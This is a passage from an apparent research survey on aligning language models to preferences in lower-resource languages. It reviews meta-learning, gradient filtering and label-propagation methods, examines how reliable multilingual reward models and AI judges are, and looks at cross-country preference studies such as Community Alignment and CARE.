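In the inner step, a copy of the model with parameters θ takes a small training step on some pairs from language τ. In the outer step, the method tests each adapted copy on fresh pairs from the same language and moves the original parameters in the direction that would have improved the copies' results. B is the number of languages in the batch, and α and η set the step sizes. After many repetitions, ordinary training on the target language's pairs starts from θ.

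Multitask training, the natural alternative, optimises parameters to work well across the languages before any adaptation. A toy model with one adjustable number shows the difference. Suppose the best value is 0 for language A and 10 for language B, and that errors in B count three times as much. Multitask training settles at 7.5. With α at 0.2, one inner step closes 60% of the distance to B's best value but only 20% of the distance to A's. Meta-learning therefore starts at about 4.3, closer to A's best value. After one inner step, the total loss is 13.7, compared with 19.5 when starting from 7.5.

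Lin and colleagues use MAML to prepare the language model itself in MAML-DPO, and to prepare the reward model and the supervised fine-tuning before it in MAML-RLHF. They report that MAML-RLHF beat standard RLHF in every setting and was competitive with multitask training.

For MAML-DPO, they prepared a small Gemma model with 270 million parameters on four Romance languages and then gave it 100 pairs from the target language. The figures are win rates against the untrained model:

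| Target language | MAML-DPO | Multitask, then DPO | DPO on 100 pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 66.9% | 66.3% | 53.8% |
| Catalan | 70.6% | 69.8% | 63.5% |
| Slovak | 79.7% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| Arabic | 75.4% | 61.1% | 53.7% |
| Indonesian | 76.9% | 63.6% | 49.0% |
| Malayalam | 65.0% | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Kannada | 78.4% | 57.4% | 59.3% |

Data from other languages clearly helped. Meta-learning added almost nothing over multitask training in French and Catalan, but it added between 8 and 21 points in the five languages outside the Romance family. The benefit was much smaller in BLOOM, a 7.1-billion-parameter model, where MAML-DPO outscored multitask training by 1.4 points in French, 2.3 in Catalan and 4.6 in Romanian.

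With 40,000 target-language pairs, the order reversed on BLOOM, and multitask training led by 2.3 to 2.9 points in all three languages. Lin and colleagues suggest that meta-learning's benefit fades once the target data outnumber the data used for preparation. That could explain why ordinary DPO caught up, but not why multitask training moved ahead, since it had the same preparation data. On the smaller Gemma model, MAML-DPO kept its lead. The reversal matters little for the languages the method is meant to help, because a language with 40,000 preference pairs is hardly short of data.

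### Does it matter which languages help?

Preparing a model on Romance languages such as Italian and Spanish gave no clear advantage in French over preparing it on more distant languages, in a test by Lin and colleagues. They prepared BLOOM on three groups of four languages, then trained it on 100 French pairs. One group was Romance, one combined Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, and one combined Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. The results overlapped within their margins of error, and the group with Vietnamese had the highest average.

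It is hard to tell from these data how encouraging this result is for languages without close relatives. The pairs came from Okapi, where ChatGPT ranked English translations of every language's answers, so the same judge supplied all the preferences. If Bengali speakers and French speakers had labelled their own pairs, preparation on Bengali might have helped French less.

The win rates have the same problem. Lin and colleagues used reward models trained on the same preference dataset as judges. A win therefore means an answer is closer to what ChatGPT ranked highly. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can learn one judge's preferences in a new language from 100 examples.

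The paper's mathematical guarantees are also limited to simplified models in which scores are linear. They guarantee faster learning than multitask training only if the languages' best parameters are arranged favourably.

### Filtering out pairs that conflict

Languages can help one another during joint training, but they can also interfere with one another. *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep the benefit and remove the interference by discarding some of the preference pairs. It compares gradients, the directions in which each language's pairs push the model's parameters, to find languages whose gradients partly oppose each other.

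The method keeps a running average gradient G for each language during a round of training. If language A's direction g conflicts with language B's direction G_B (meaning that their dot product is negative), it removes the conflicting part:

$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g\cdot G_B}{\|G_B\|^2}\,G_B$$

For example, if g is (3, 1) and G_B is (−1, 2), their dot product is −1. The formula changes g to (2.8, 1.4), which has a dot product of zero with G_B and so no longer conflicts with it. After doing this for every pair of languages, the method adds the corrected directions to get one shared direction. In the next round, it calculates the gradient of each new preference pair and keeps the half of the pairs whose gradients point closest to the shared direction.

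Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 and a smaller Gemma 2 model on ten languages, with only 100 translated English prompts in each. The models wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them by following an English instruction, so again no person gave a preference. GPT-4o compared the results with the starting models. The best win rates over five rounds were:

| Pairs used for training | Llama 3, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 2 billion |
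|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 66.5% | 59.5% |
| A random half | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| The half with the largest score gaps | 70.6% | 67.7% |
| The half with the least conflict | 72.6% | 68.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that languages interfere with one another and that their filter reduces the problem. The third row makes this less certain, because a filter that ignores language produced most of the same gain by keeping the pairs with the largest gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. Perhaps both filters mainly remove pairs that the model had mislabelled, though not exactly the same ones, since the two selections overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. Applying the gradient filter to several batches of English pairs would help to settle this. If it helped just as much there, conflict between languages could not be the reason.

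The experiment also provides evidence against serious interference between languages. Llama 3 averaged a 66.1% win rate when Li and colleagues trained it separately on each language with 1,000 prompts, and 66.5% when they trained it jointly with a tenth as many prompts per language. With Gemma, joint training was about 10 points better than separate training, mostly because of gains in languages such as Arabic, Korean and German, where the model was initially weak.

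Gradient filtering becomes risky if the preferences come from real speakers. Suppose Korean users want a more formal tone than speakers of the other nine languages. The preference pairs that show this could produce gradients that conflict with those from the other languages, and the filter would then be likely to discard them. This experiment had no such preferences to lose, because each model labelled its own answers.

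### Making a few hundred judgements go further

A community that can label 500 pairs might do better to extend its own judgements than to import someone else's. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, propose a way to do this. It relies on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text:

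1. People label up to 500 pairs of answers.
2. The model reads each answer, and the method records the activations from its middle layers at the last token.
3. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers, learns to separate chosen from rejected answers.
4. The probe labels up to 50,000 further pairs, and DPO or a similar method trains the model on them.

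The probe's labels matched the original ones about 75% of the time on Nectar, 62% on UltraFeedback and 57% to 62% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Two people labelling HH-RLHF agree only about 63% of the time, so the probe may be close to the best possible result on that dataset.

Training can still work with labels this noisy. If the probe is right 62% of the time, it labels 31,000 of 50,000 pairs correctly, 12,000 more than it gets wrong. This calculation is too optimistic because it treats the errors as random. A probe that favours long answers will make the same mistake thousands of times, and the language model will learn it. Galatolo and Beloucif nevertheless report that their method consistently beat direct training on the same number of human labels, with a Qwen model as the judge.

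Asking a model directly which answer is better was less reliable for human preferences. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with the labels 89.9% of the time on Nectar and 71.2% on UltraFeedback, where the labels came from language models. On HH-RLHF, which people labelled, it agreed 47.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Noise in HH-RLHF must explain part of the difference, but the probe did better on the same data.

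Galatolo and Beloucif also examined PRISM, a collection of preferences from people with varied cultural backgrounds. In a model that had only been pretrained, the activations for chosen and rejected answers had clearly different averages. In the version with standard preference training, the difference was much smaller or absent. They infer that preference training can erase information about what less typical groups prefer. If this holds up, the chatbots with the most preference training would be the worst annotators for these groups. But the evidence is mostly the distance between averages, and a smaller distance doesn't prove that the information is gone.

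The method's value for lower-resource languages is still an inference. Probes predicted volunteers' preferences with 65% to 69% accuracy in seven languages, but these were large languages such as German, Chinese and Japanese. For African languages, the study used labels for positive or negative sentiment, and classifying sentiment is a different task from judging answers. The main training experiments used HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Nectar, all in English.

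### What borrowing leaves out

In the experiments as they were run, the preferences had much the same origin:

| Method | Where the preferences came from |
|---|---|
| MAPO | The model's own English answers |
| ICR | English pairs labelled by a language model |
| CRPO | English pairs from the same dataset, translated |
| MAML-DPO and MAML-RLHF | Mainly ChatGPT's rankings of answers translated into English |
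| ConGrad | The model's own scores, under an English instruction |
| Label propagation | English pairs labelled by people or language models |

Suppose Swahili speakers would agree with the English label on 90% of pairs. About 270 of 2,700 translated pairs would then have the wrong label for them, as would about 2,700 of 27,000. A larger dataset trains the model more thoroughly on the same errors, and no weighting scheme can correct them, because the data doesn't show which labels are wrong. If Swahili speakers labelled a hundred pairs, about ten of their labels would differ from the English ones. Ten may be enough if they follow a simple pattern, such as a preference for more formal greetings, but probably not if each reflects a different custom.

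For many purposes, 90% agreement would be a great improvement. A model that can barely hold a conversation in Bengali has more urgent problems than a bias towards English preferences, and CRPO's results suggest that translated pairs can help with those problems when the base model is good enough. However, the 90% figure is only an assumption, and the tests in these studies, which mostly relied on AI judges, do not measure the actual rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their translated questions may miss how well a model handles local culture.

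Meta-learning and label propagation are the most promising of these methods for local preferences, because both can start from judgements by speakers of the language. A small change to Lin and colleagues' experiment could test this. A team could replace the 100 pairs from ChatGPT with 100 from Swahili speakers, choose prompts on which Swahili and English speakers are likely to differ, and ask a second group of Swahili speakers to compare the resulting answers.

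## How reliable are reward models and AI judges outside English?

In most experiments so far, one model labelled the preference pairs or scored the answers, and another evaluated whether training had worked. If both models miss the same fault, training can make it more common while the reported win rate rises.

Suppose Korean readers dislike answers with the wrong level of politeness, but the labelling model and the judge both score answers on detail and not on politeness. After training, the chatbot's new answer is more detailed than its old one in 70 of 100 comparisons, so its win rate under the judge is 70%. If Korean readers would prefer the old answer in 40 of those 70 cases because the new one has the wrong level of politeness, and would agree with the judge on the other 60 comparisons, the win rate among readers is only 30%.

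Dang and colleagues used a judge and a reward model from different companies. This guards against one developer's quirks, but not against faults common to models trained mostly on English.

### Do researchers check their judges?

People usually trust AI judges because of a 2023 result in which GPT-4 agreed with human judgements of English answers more than 80% of the time. The same work found that AI judges are sensitive to the order of the answers and tend to favour their own answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys research that used these judges in other languages. Its search of titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-processing research, found 650 papers on AI judges up to November 2025. Of these, 33 used a judge to evaluate answers or other text in multilingual or lower-resource settings.

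The survey lists 26 of the 33 papers as using an OpenAI model as a judge, and only one as combining several judges' verdicts. It concludes that researchers tend to trust AI judges too much in these settings. Many of the papers compared their judge with people or with known correct answers, but the survey counts a comparison in even one language, and a check in Spanish, for example, is weak support for results in Telugu.

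### Accuracy on translated pairs

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench*, the multilingual test that researchers now commonly use to choose a reward model or judge. They used Google Translate to translate RewardBench, a set of 2,985 English preference pairs. People checked the translations and removed prompts with several errors or concepts specific to English. About 2,870 pairs per language remained, half of them on reasoning and the rest on safety and chat. A model passes a pair if it prefers the answer marked as chosen, so guessing gives 50%.

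The paper counts 23 languages besides English, but its results by language list only 22. These include Spanish, Chinese, Hebrew, Persian and Ukrainian, but no African languages.

All the models did worse on the translated pairs than on the English originals. On average, AI judges lost 3 points, while reward models that output a score and DPO-trained models whose probabilities served as scores both lost more than 8. Among the ten best models, the average loss was about 6 points on chat and safety but only about 2 on reasoning. A wrong calculation is presumably easier to recognise in an unfamiliar language than a slightly unhelpful reply.

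Averages across languages can hide serious weaknesses, and so can tests in a single language. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French, but an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1 scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew.

Translation errors may account for some of the loss. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Better translations than Google's might therefore raise it further.

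### Newer models do better

GPT-4 Turbo had the best average in 2024, at 83.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 81.1%. In 2026, *CroCo* (Zhang et al.) reported 88.2% for its Skywork reward model and 90.8% for its main judge, Qwen3.6-35B. Qwen3.6 made about 44% fewer errors than GPT-4 Turbo, despite being a fairly small open model. Newer judges are not always more accurate, however, as the paper's second judge, Magistral, scored only 78.9%. Some of the improvement may also come from newer models having trained on the test pairs, which have been public since 2024.

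The gap between English and other languages has narrowed too. *mR3* reports that the open model Qwen3-14B scored 89.7% on the English pairs and 88.5% on the translated ones.

Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found a similarly small gap in a harder setting. They asked models to choose between two answers to a question about an image, in 25 languages. They added Bengali to M-RewardBench's languages, and also Kazakh because they considered none of the existing languages low-resource. GPT-5 was right 81.7% of the time in English and 80.6% in Kazakh.

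Cheaper models were much less accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 51.9% in Kazakh, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 37.9%, partly because the test counts unreadable replies as errors. Language was not their main problem on this set of images, since they scored only 54.6% and 40.2% in English. The paper nevertheless describes some of these cheaper models as doing well in English but collapsing outside it.

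### Whose preferences does a translated pair contain?

Because translated pairs keep their English labels, a high score in Hindi doesn't show that a model prefers the answers Hindi speakers would choose. Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to judge a sample of the pairs. The speakers agreed with the English labels between 80% and 87% of the time at first, and between 94% and 98% after the team refined the data. The higher figures are weaker evidence that preferences survive translation than they appear, because the team did more than fix translations. Most of the disagreements concerned safety, where an annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels to match what the safety section was meant to test.

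That is reasonable for testing whether models prefer refusals to harmful help, but it means the final agreement figures can't show whether speakers of the three languages naturally share the English preferences. Gureja and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't explicitly test cultural preferences, and they report some cases in which the preferred answer changed between English and another language.

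For comparison, *mR3* also reports accuracy on INDOPREF, the dataset that native Indonesian speakers wrote and judged:

| Model | English pairs | Translated pairs, average | INDOPREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7% | 88.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6% | 89.0% | 68.4% |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 79.7% | 79.5% | 48.2% |

Accuracy is about 15 to 30 points lower on the Indonesian pairs than on the translated ones. Indonesian itself is unlikely to be the cause, because the ten best models in Gureja and colleagues' test all did at least as well on translated Indonesian pairs as on the average language. M-Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge several languages, scored slightly below chance on INDOPREF. A smaller version reached 60.1%, so the larger one may have had a technical fault.

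The INDOPREF pairs may be harder to judge, which could explain some of the drop without any difference in Indonesian tastes. The pairs come from ratings of five answers to each prompt, so many probably contain two answers of similar quality, on which people also disagree.

Another part of M-RewardBench, which uses human ratings of translations between English and either German or Chinese, shows that translations of similar quality are much harder to judge. GPT-4o agreed with the human ratings 95% of the time when it compared the best and worst German translations of an English text, but 61% of the time when the two translations had similar ratings. Each figure comes from only 100 pairs, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

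### The same answer with a different verdict

An evaluator can also be inconsistent, giving one verdict on an answer in English and another on its translation. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured this with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two sets of verdicts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when the verdicts agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

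Agreement with English tended to be higher for European languages than for others. On one set of maths problems, the kappa between Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu and in English was 0.002, which means that the Telugu verdicts contained almost no information about the English ones. Since a solution's correctness doesn't depend on its language, the verdicts in at least one of the languages must have been close to useless. Most of the verdicts may still have matched, because if a judge accepts 95% of answers in each language at random, its verdicts will match about 90% of the time even though kappa is zero.

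Zhou and colleagues looked at scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. They gave four AI judges and four reward models the same M-RewardBench content in different languages. The AI judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, and their average ratings differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-rated languages.

Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, and English, Italian, French and Spanish the lowest. For the reward models, languages with less text online tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of −0.81 between a language's rank by average score and its rank by share of web pages. We would expect the opposite if models gave lower scores to text they processed poorly.

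The pattern appeared across models from different developers. The size of the shift for a given language was not always similar across models, but the languages at the extremes were mostly the same. A researcher who checked one model against another could therefore miss the bias.

It also appeared in GPT-4.1-mini and in a version of Qwen3-32B that reasons before answering. Neither model was near the frontier when the study came out in July 2026, although Zhou and colleagues call them frontier models. Qwen3's average ratings on safety questions differed by 1.28 points between languages, more than twice the shift in the main group of judges.

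Translation might explain part of the result. Zhou and colleagues describe M-RewardBench as professionally translated, but Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate and had people check its output. Machine translation can smooth out clumsy wording, which might raise an answer's score. This would fit the low scores for English, the only language with no translated text. It would not easily explain why Hindi scored higher than Italian, since Google Translate was used for both.

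Zhou and colleagues suspected that reward models give higher scores when they are uncertain. To test this, they measured how unlikely each answer's tokens were, in total, under the language model each reward model was built on. Languages whose answers were harder to predict got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.81. Within a single language, however, chat answers that were harder to predict usually got lower scores. Language also still helped predict the score after they accounted for uncertainty. Uncertainty therefore probably explains part of the difference in scores between languages, but nobody has yet identified the rest of the explanation.

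### Which uses does the bias harm?

The bias does most harm when a developer applies one cut-off score to every language. Suppose scores in each language follow a bell curve, and one language's average is half a standard deviation above the overall average while another's is the same amount below. With a cut-off at the overall median, 69% of answers pass in the first language and 31% in the second, even if the answers have the same content.

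With one Skywork reward model, 23% of English answers to safety questions passed the cut-off, compared with 67% of Ukrainian answers. If the cut-off serves as a safety filter, harmful answers are more likely to get through in Ukrainian. A developer who looked only at pairwise accuracy would have seen nothing alarming, because the same model ranked the better answer first in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs.

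The same problem affects pooled training data. A developer who keeps the top-scoring tenth of all answers will keep too many in Hindi and too few in French.

Subtracting each language's average score, a simple remedy, reduced the gap in pass rates by 60.9% on average. It can't remove the gap completely, partly because scores vary more in some languages than in others.

Preference pairs within one language should be less affected, because a constant shift in scores cancels out. But the shift is not entirely constant. After Zhou and colleagues subtracted the averages, 18.8% of the remaining variation came from individual items scoring unusually high or low in particular languages, which can reverse the ranking of a close pair. The study therefore supports ranking answers within a language over comparing raw scores between languages, but it doesn't show that every such ranking is reliable.

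### Can reward models recognise cultural differences?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues built CARB, a test of cultural awareness with 8,576 questions about ten cultures. Each culture is represented by one language, such as Arabic, Thai, Korean or Spanish. The questions cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language (especially idioms), and each has four answers, one of them correct.

Much of the source material was in English, including a guide to world cultures and the World Values Survey. GPT-4o turned statements about cultures into questions and translated prompts into the relevant languages, and three people then corrected them. Strong language models wrote the right answers using a reference text about the culture in question, and models given a text that did not match the culture wrote the wrong ones. Three annotators checked 200 questions per culture and agreed more than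 80% of the time.

A right answer in CARB is therefore one that fits a written account of a culture, rather than one that people from that culture preferred to three others. The World Values Survey does contain people's own opinions, but a national majority's opinion is only a rough guide to what one speaker wants from a chatbot.

Large language models acting as judges did best, led by Qwen3-235B at 76.5% and GPT-4.1 at 75.9%. The best reward model that outputs a score was the Skywork model mentioned earlier, at 73%. Safety was the easiest area and values the hardest.

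The AI judges didn't do best in English. GPT-4.1 scored 85.3% on the German questions, 71.5% on the English ones and 70.4% on the Arabic ones. But the questions differ between cultures, so the German ones may just be easier, and the scores don't show that GPT-4.1 understands Germany better than it understands the English-speaking world.

### Are they relying on surface cues?

A model can score well on such a test by favouring answers that mention the right country. To find out how much this happened, Zhang, Chen and colleagues edited 100 answers in each of Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. One edit changed the central cultural fact but kept explicit labels such as the country's name. The other edits kept the fact but either removed the labels, changed the answer's language or rephrased it.

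If an answer says that people in China give money in red envelopes at New Year, changing "red" to "white", the colour for funeral gifts, makes it badly wrong, so its score should fall a lot. Deleting "in China" should hardly change the score if the question was already about China.

One of the five reward models that output a score and two of the five language models behaved this way. The other seven reacted more to the surface edits than to the change of fact. A chatbot trained with one of these weaker models might learn to name the culture more often without becoming more accurate about it.

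The evidence is weaker for the language models because the researchers measured how likely each model was to generate the edited answer, rather than asking it for a new verdict after each edit. A model could assign a low probability to a sentence and still judge it correctly.

The team also trained Qwen models to write down criteria suited to the culture before choosing an answer. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. Most of this gain probably came from the training data rather than the new method, because an existing judge of the same size improved from 54.6% to 75.5% when the researchers retrained it on the same data. That data included human annotations from HelpSteer3 and CARE, another set of preferences about cultural questions.

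### Training a judge for 72 languages

In *mR3*, David Anugraha and colleagues tried to cover many more languages, gathering over 3 million examples in 125 languages. Some were human preferences from Chatbot Arena votes and HelpSteer3. Others were questions about general knowledge, maths, code and safety with known answers. Where an example had no scoring guidelines, GPT-4.1 wrote them.

The open model GPT-OSS-120B then judged each example under three conditions:

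| Condition | Language of the guidelines | Language of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | English |
| 2 | The example's language | English |
| 3 | The example's language | The example's language |

The team kept an example only if GPT-OSS-120B reached the labelled answer in all three conditions. They also removed examples that a smaller version of the model could consistently solve. From the remaining 441,199, they selected 100,000 in 72 languages, favouring harder ones. They then trained Qwen3 models on this set to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and verdicts.

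This filter is sensible for questions with a correct answer, but when applied to human preferences it discards every vote that differs from GPT-OSS-120B's choice. Many of those votes will have been careless, but others may have reflected a preference that the model had not learned. A Polish user's vote for the blunter of two answers could help a judge learn what Polish users prefer, but the filter removes that vote if GPT-OSS-120B chose the other answer.

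The results are consistent with this concern, though they don't prove it. The 14-billion-parameter mR3 model scored 89.2% on the translated pairs, slightly ahead of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. On INDOPREF it scored 74.1%, less than a percentage point above the Qwen3 model it was built on.

English remained the best language for both guidelines and reasoning, but training helped most when the models reasoned in the language of the example. Trained models that reasoned in that language did better than the original Qwen3 models did with English throughout. Reasoning in the example's language makes a judge more useful to people who don't read English, because they can follow its reasons and notice mistakes.

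Anugraha and colleagues also used the 14-billion-parameter mR3 model to label preference pairs, then trained a larger Qwen3 model on them with DPO. The trained model's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over 23 languages, rose from 39.1% to 45.2%. Using labels from Nemotron-Multilingual-49B instead raised it to 47.0%. GPT-4.1-mini was also the judge, and bias towards its own answers probably affected all three figures, so the increases are more informative than the levels. INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, provides better evidence because it has an answer key. Accuracy on it rose from 65.0% to 68.8% with mR3's labels and to 66.1% with Nemotron's.

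Unlike most of this research, the project asked native speakers to assess the models' written reasoning. Twenty annotators in 12 languages rated it from 1 to 3. When reasoning in the annotators' languages, the mR3 model averaged 2.78 for factual accuracy and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for the original Qwen3 model. Annotators described mR3's reasoning as more fluent and better suited to their culture, and several preferred it to reasoning in English.

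The study had fewer than two annotators per language on average, so it supports few conclusions about any single language. The ratings also measure the quality of the explanations, and an explanation can be accurate and logical but still favour the answer that an annotator likes less.

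## Do people in different countries and languages prefer different answers?

People in different countries and languages prefer different answers when the question concerns local customs, facts or turns of phrase. For everyday requests, the largest survey so far found much the same range of preferences in all five countries it covered, and a lot of disagreement within each one. An Arabic speaker's judgement can therefore help a model explain an Arabic proverb, but a user's writing in Arabic is a much less reliable guide to whether they want a religious or a secular answer.

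### A survey in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports the Community Alignment study, which Meta ran with the polling company YouGov. The researchers surveyed 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples matched to each country's population on traits such as age, gender and education. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother, and picked the best of four short answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model, two expressed opposite values, and the last balanced the two.

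For about 70% of the prompts, the values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes around the world:

- **Traditional or secular-rational:** religion, family ties and respect for authority at one end, reason and individual choice at the other.
- **Survival or self-expression:** economic and physical security at one end, personal autonomy and diversity at the other.

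A secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0, and a person's score was the average of their choices. The other dimension was scored the same way. The distributions looked very similar in all five countries, with scores clustered around the middle but many people clearly in each of the four combinations of values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues conclude that the two dimensions explain variation within countries but not between them, at least for prompts like these. The same dimensions do separate countries in the World Values Survey, but that survey asks about God, abortion and national pride, which rarely come up in requests such as one for a travel blog headline.

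Some of the disagreement within countries is surely real, but part of it is chance, so the true spread is probably narrower than it looks. A participant saw about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, or seven on each if the split was even. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so a typical American score is based on about three choices. If everyone had chosen at random among the other three answers, about 30% of people would have scored below 0.25 or above 0.75.

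The similarity between countries may also be overstated. The researchers did not translate a few prompts that made little sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, the American college admissions test. This is sensible for a survey, but it removes questions on which countries would obviously differ. The main analysis also excludes the choices where people picked the default answer, which they did 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. With about 60,000 choices per country, sampling error can't explain a gap of 26 points. Perhaps the default answer suits American tastes best, or perhaps more participants in India clicked without reading, which would pull India's figure towards the 25% expected by chance.

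### How narrow were the models' answers?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge whether, and in which direction, each answer leaned from the balanced answer. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly every model's answers were, on average, secular-rational and self-expressive. The study's best-known figure is that these scores match the preferences of only 41% of people. The team calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each dimension and counting the people who scored at least that high on both.

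The default Llama answer usually leaned the same way as the other models' answers, and people in every country picked it more often than the 25% expected from random choice. Many of them may have liked it for reasons unrelated to values. The 59% figure therefore doesn't mean that 59% of people dislike what chatbots write.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later work also finds little variation. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared the values in models' answers to English and Chinese prompts. GPT's and DeepSeek's answers each differed significantly between the two languages on two dimensions, but most comparisons showed no significant difference. The paper calls this potentially concerning because it suggests one profile for everyone.

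A model isn't necessarily better for giving different answers in different languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote in Swiss referendums, in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes. Mistral's model did so on only 50%, and voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused many of the Romansh questions. Nothing suggests that Romansh speakers want a chatbot with such different politics. In the Community Alignment study, some models gave answers in Hindi that were more traditional and more concerned with security, although the Indian participants' preferences resembled everyone else's.

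### Why more annotators wouldn't help

The models' similarity causes a problem for anyone collecting preferences, because models usually write the answers that people compare. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, no one can express a preference for a religious one.

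We can show this with the scores from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose person u gives answer y the score

$$r_u(y) = q(y) + w_u v(y)$$

where q is quality that everyone values, v is 1 for a religious answer and 0 for a secular one, and w_u is how much this person wants religious content. As before, only the difference between two answers' scores affects the choice:

$$r_u(y_1) - r_u(y_2) = q(y_1) - q(y_2) + w_u\big(v(y_1) - v(y_2)\big)$$

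If both answers are secular, the last term is zero, so w_u has no effect. A devout user and an atheist will vote the same way on average, and a million more votes would only make the estimate of q more precise. But if the answers are equally good and one of them is religious, someone with w_u = 2 picks it about 88% of the time and someone with w_u = −2 about 12% of the time. A handful of such comparisons would be enough to tell the two users apart.

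### Negatively correlated sampling

The usual way to get four answers is to run the model four times. Each run ignores the others, so the model can easily produce its favourite answer four times over. Suppose it writes a religious answer 4% of the time. The chance that a set of four contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.96^4 \approx 15\%$$

and the other 85% of sets can't reveal who wants one.

Under negatively correlated sampling, an answer of one kind makes another of the same kind less likely in that set. Say the first answer still has a 4% chance of being religious, but the chance rises to 25% for each later answer as long as none has appeared. Then the figure becomes

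$$1 - 0.96 \times 0.75^3 \approx 60\%$$

These two results match the study's measurements for traditional answers, which appeared in 15% of ordinary sets and 60% of negatively correlated ones, averaged over the models. Answers that expressed survival values appeared in 30% of ordinary sets and 53% of negatively correlated ones.

To produce a negatively correlated set, one model writes all four answers together, under an instruction to make them represent diverse values. When a user says they are procrastinating and asks to chat, four separate runs of GPT-4o all open with "Of course!" and ask much the same question. The answers in the negatively correlated set differ in ways people can disagree about. One suggests spending five minutes on the task, while another points out that life isn't all about productivity.

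To test whether this helps training, Zhang, Milli and colleagues used prompts from the PRISM dataset, many of which concern values. GPT-4o, not a person, picked the answer that best expressed a given value, and also judged the trained models. These are the results of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A win means that the trained model's answer expressed the value more strongly than the original model's:

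| Value to learn | Separate answers from one model | Separate answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

The trained model learned little more from the answers of 21 models than from those of one, which is fairly good evidence that the 21 models write alike. The paper describes win rates of around 70% to 90% for fine-tuning with the new method, which is generous because some combinations did much worse, as low as 54.6%. Using GPT-4o as both labeller and judge matters less here than in most studies, because the question is whether a model can learn any consistent preference, regardless of whose it is.

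The researchers then collected a public dataset this way, also called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The annotators were a different group from the survey participants and were told to follow their own opinions. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten annotators judged the same set of answers, so other researchers can measure how much they disagreed. The instructions were in English and annotators had to write their explanations in English, so a Hindi speaker who knows no English, and who arguably most needs a good Hindi chatbot, could not take part.

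### Questions with local answers

The survey covered requests that people make everywhere. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) instead collected 3,490 questions tied to particular cultures. Most concern Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture, and 1,245 concern other cultures. For each question, native speakers rated answers from nine models on a scale from 1 to 10, and the highest- and lowest-rated answers formed a preference pair.

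Guo and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on these pairs, and compared the results with training on general preference data, such as a machine translation of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers against human reference answers, on 150 test questions per culture:

| Model and language | Before training | Translated UltraFeedback | CARE |
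|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, Chinese | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Qwen 2.5, Chinese | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1, Chinese | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Mistral, Chinese | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 |
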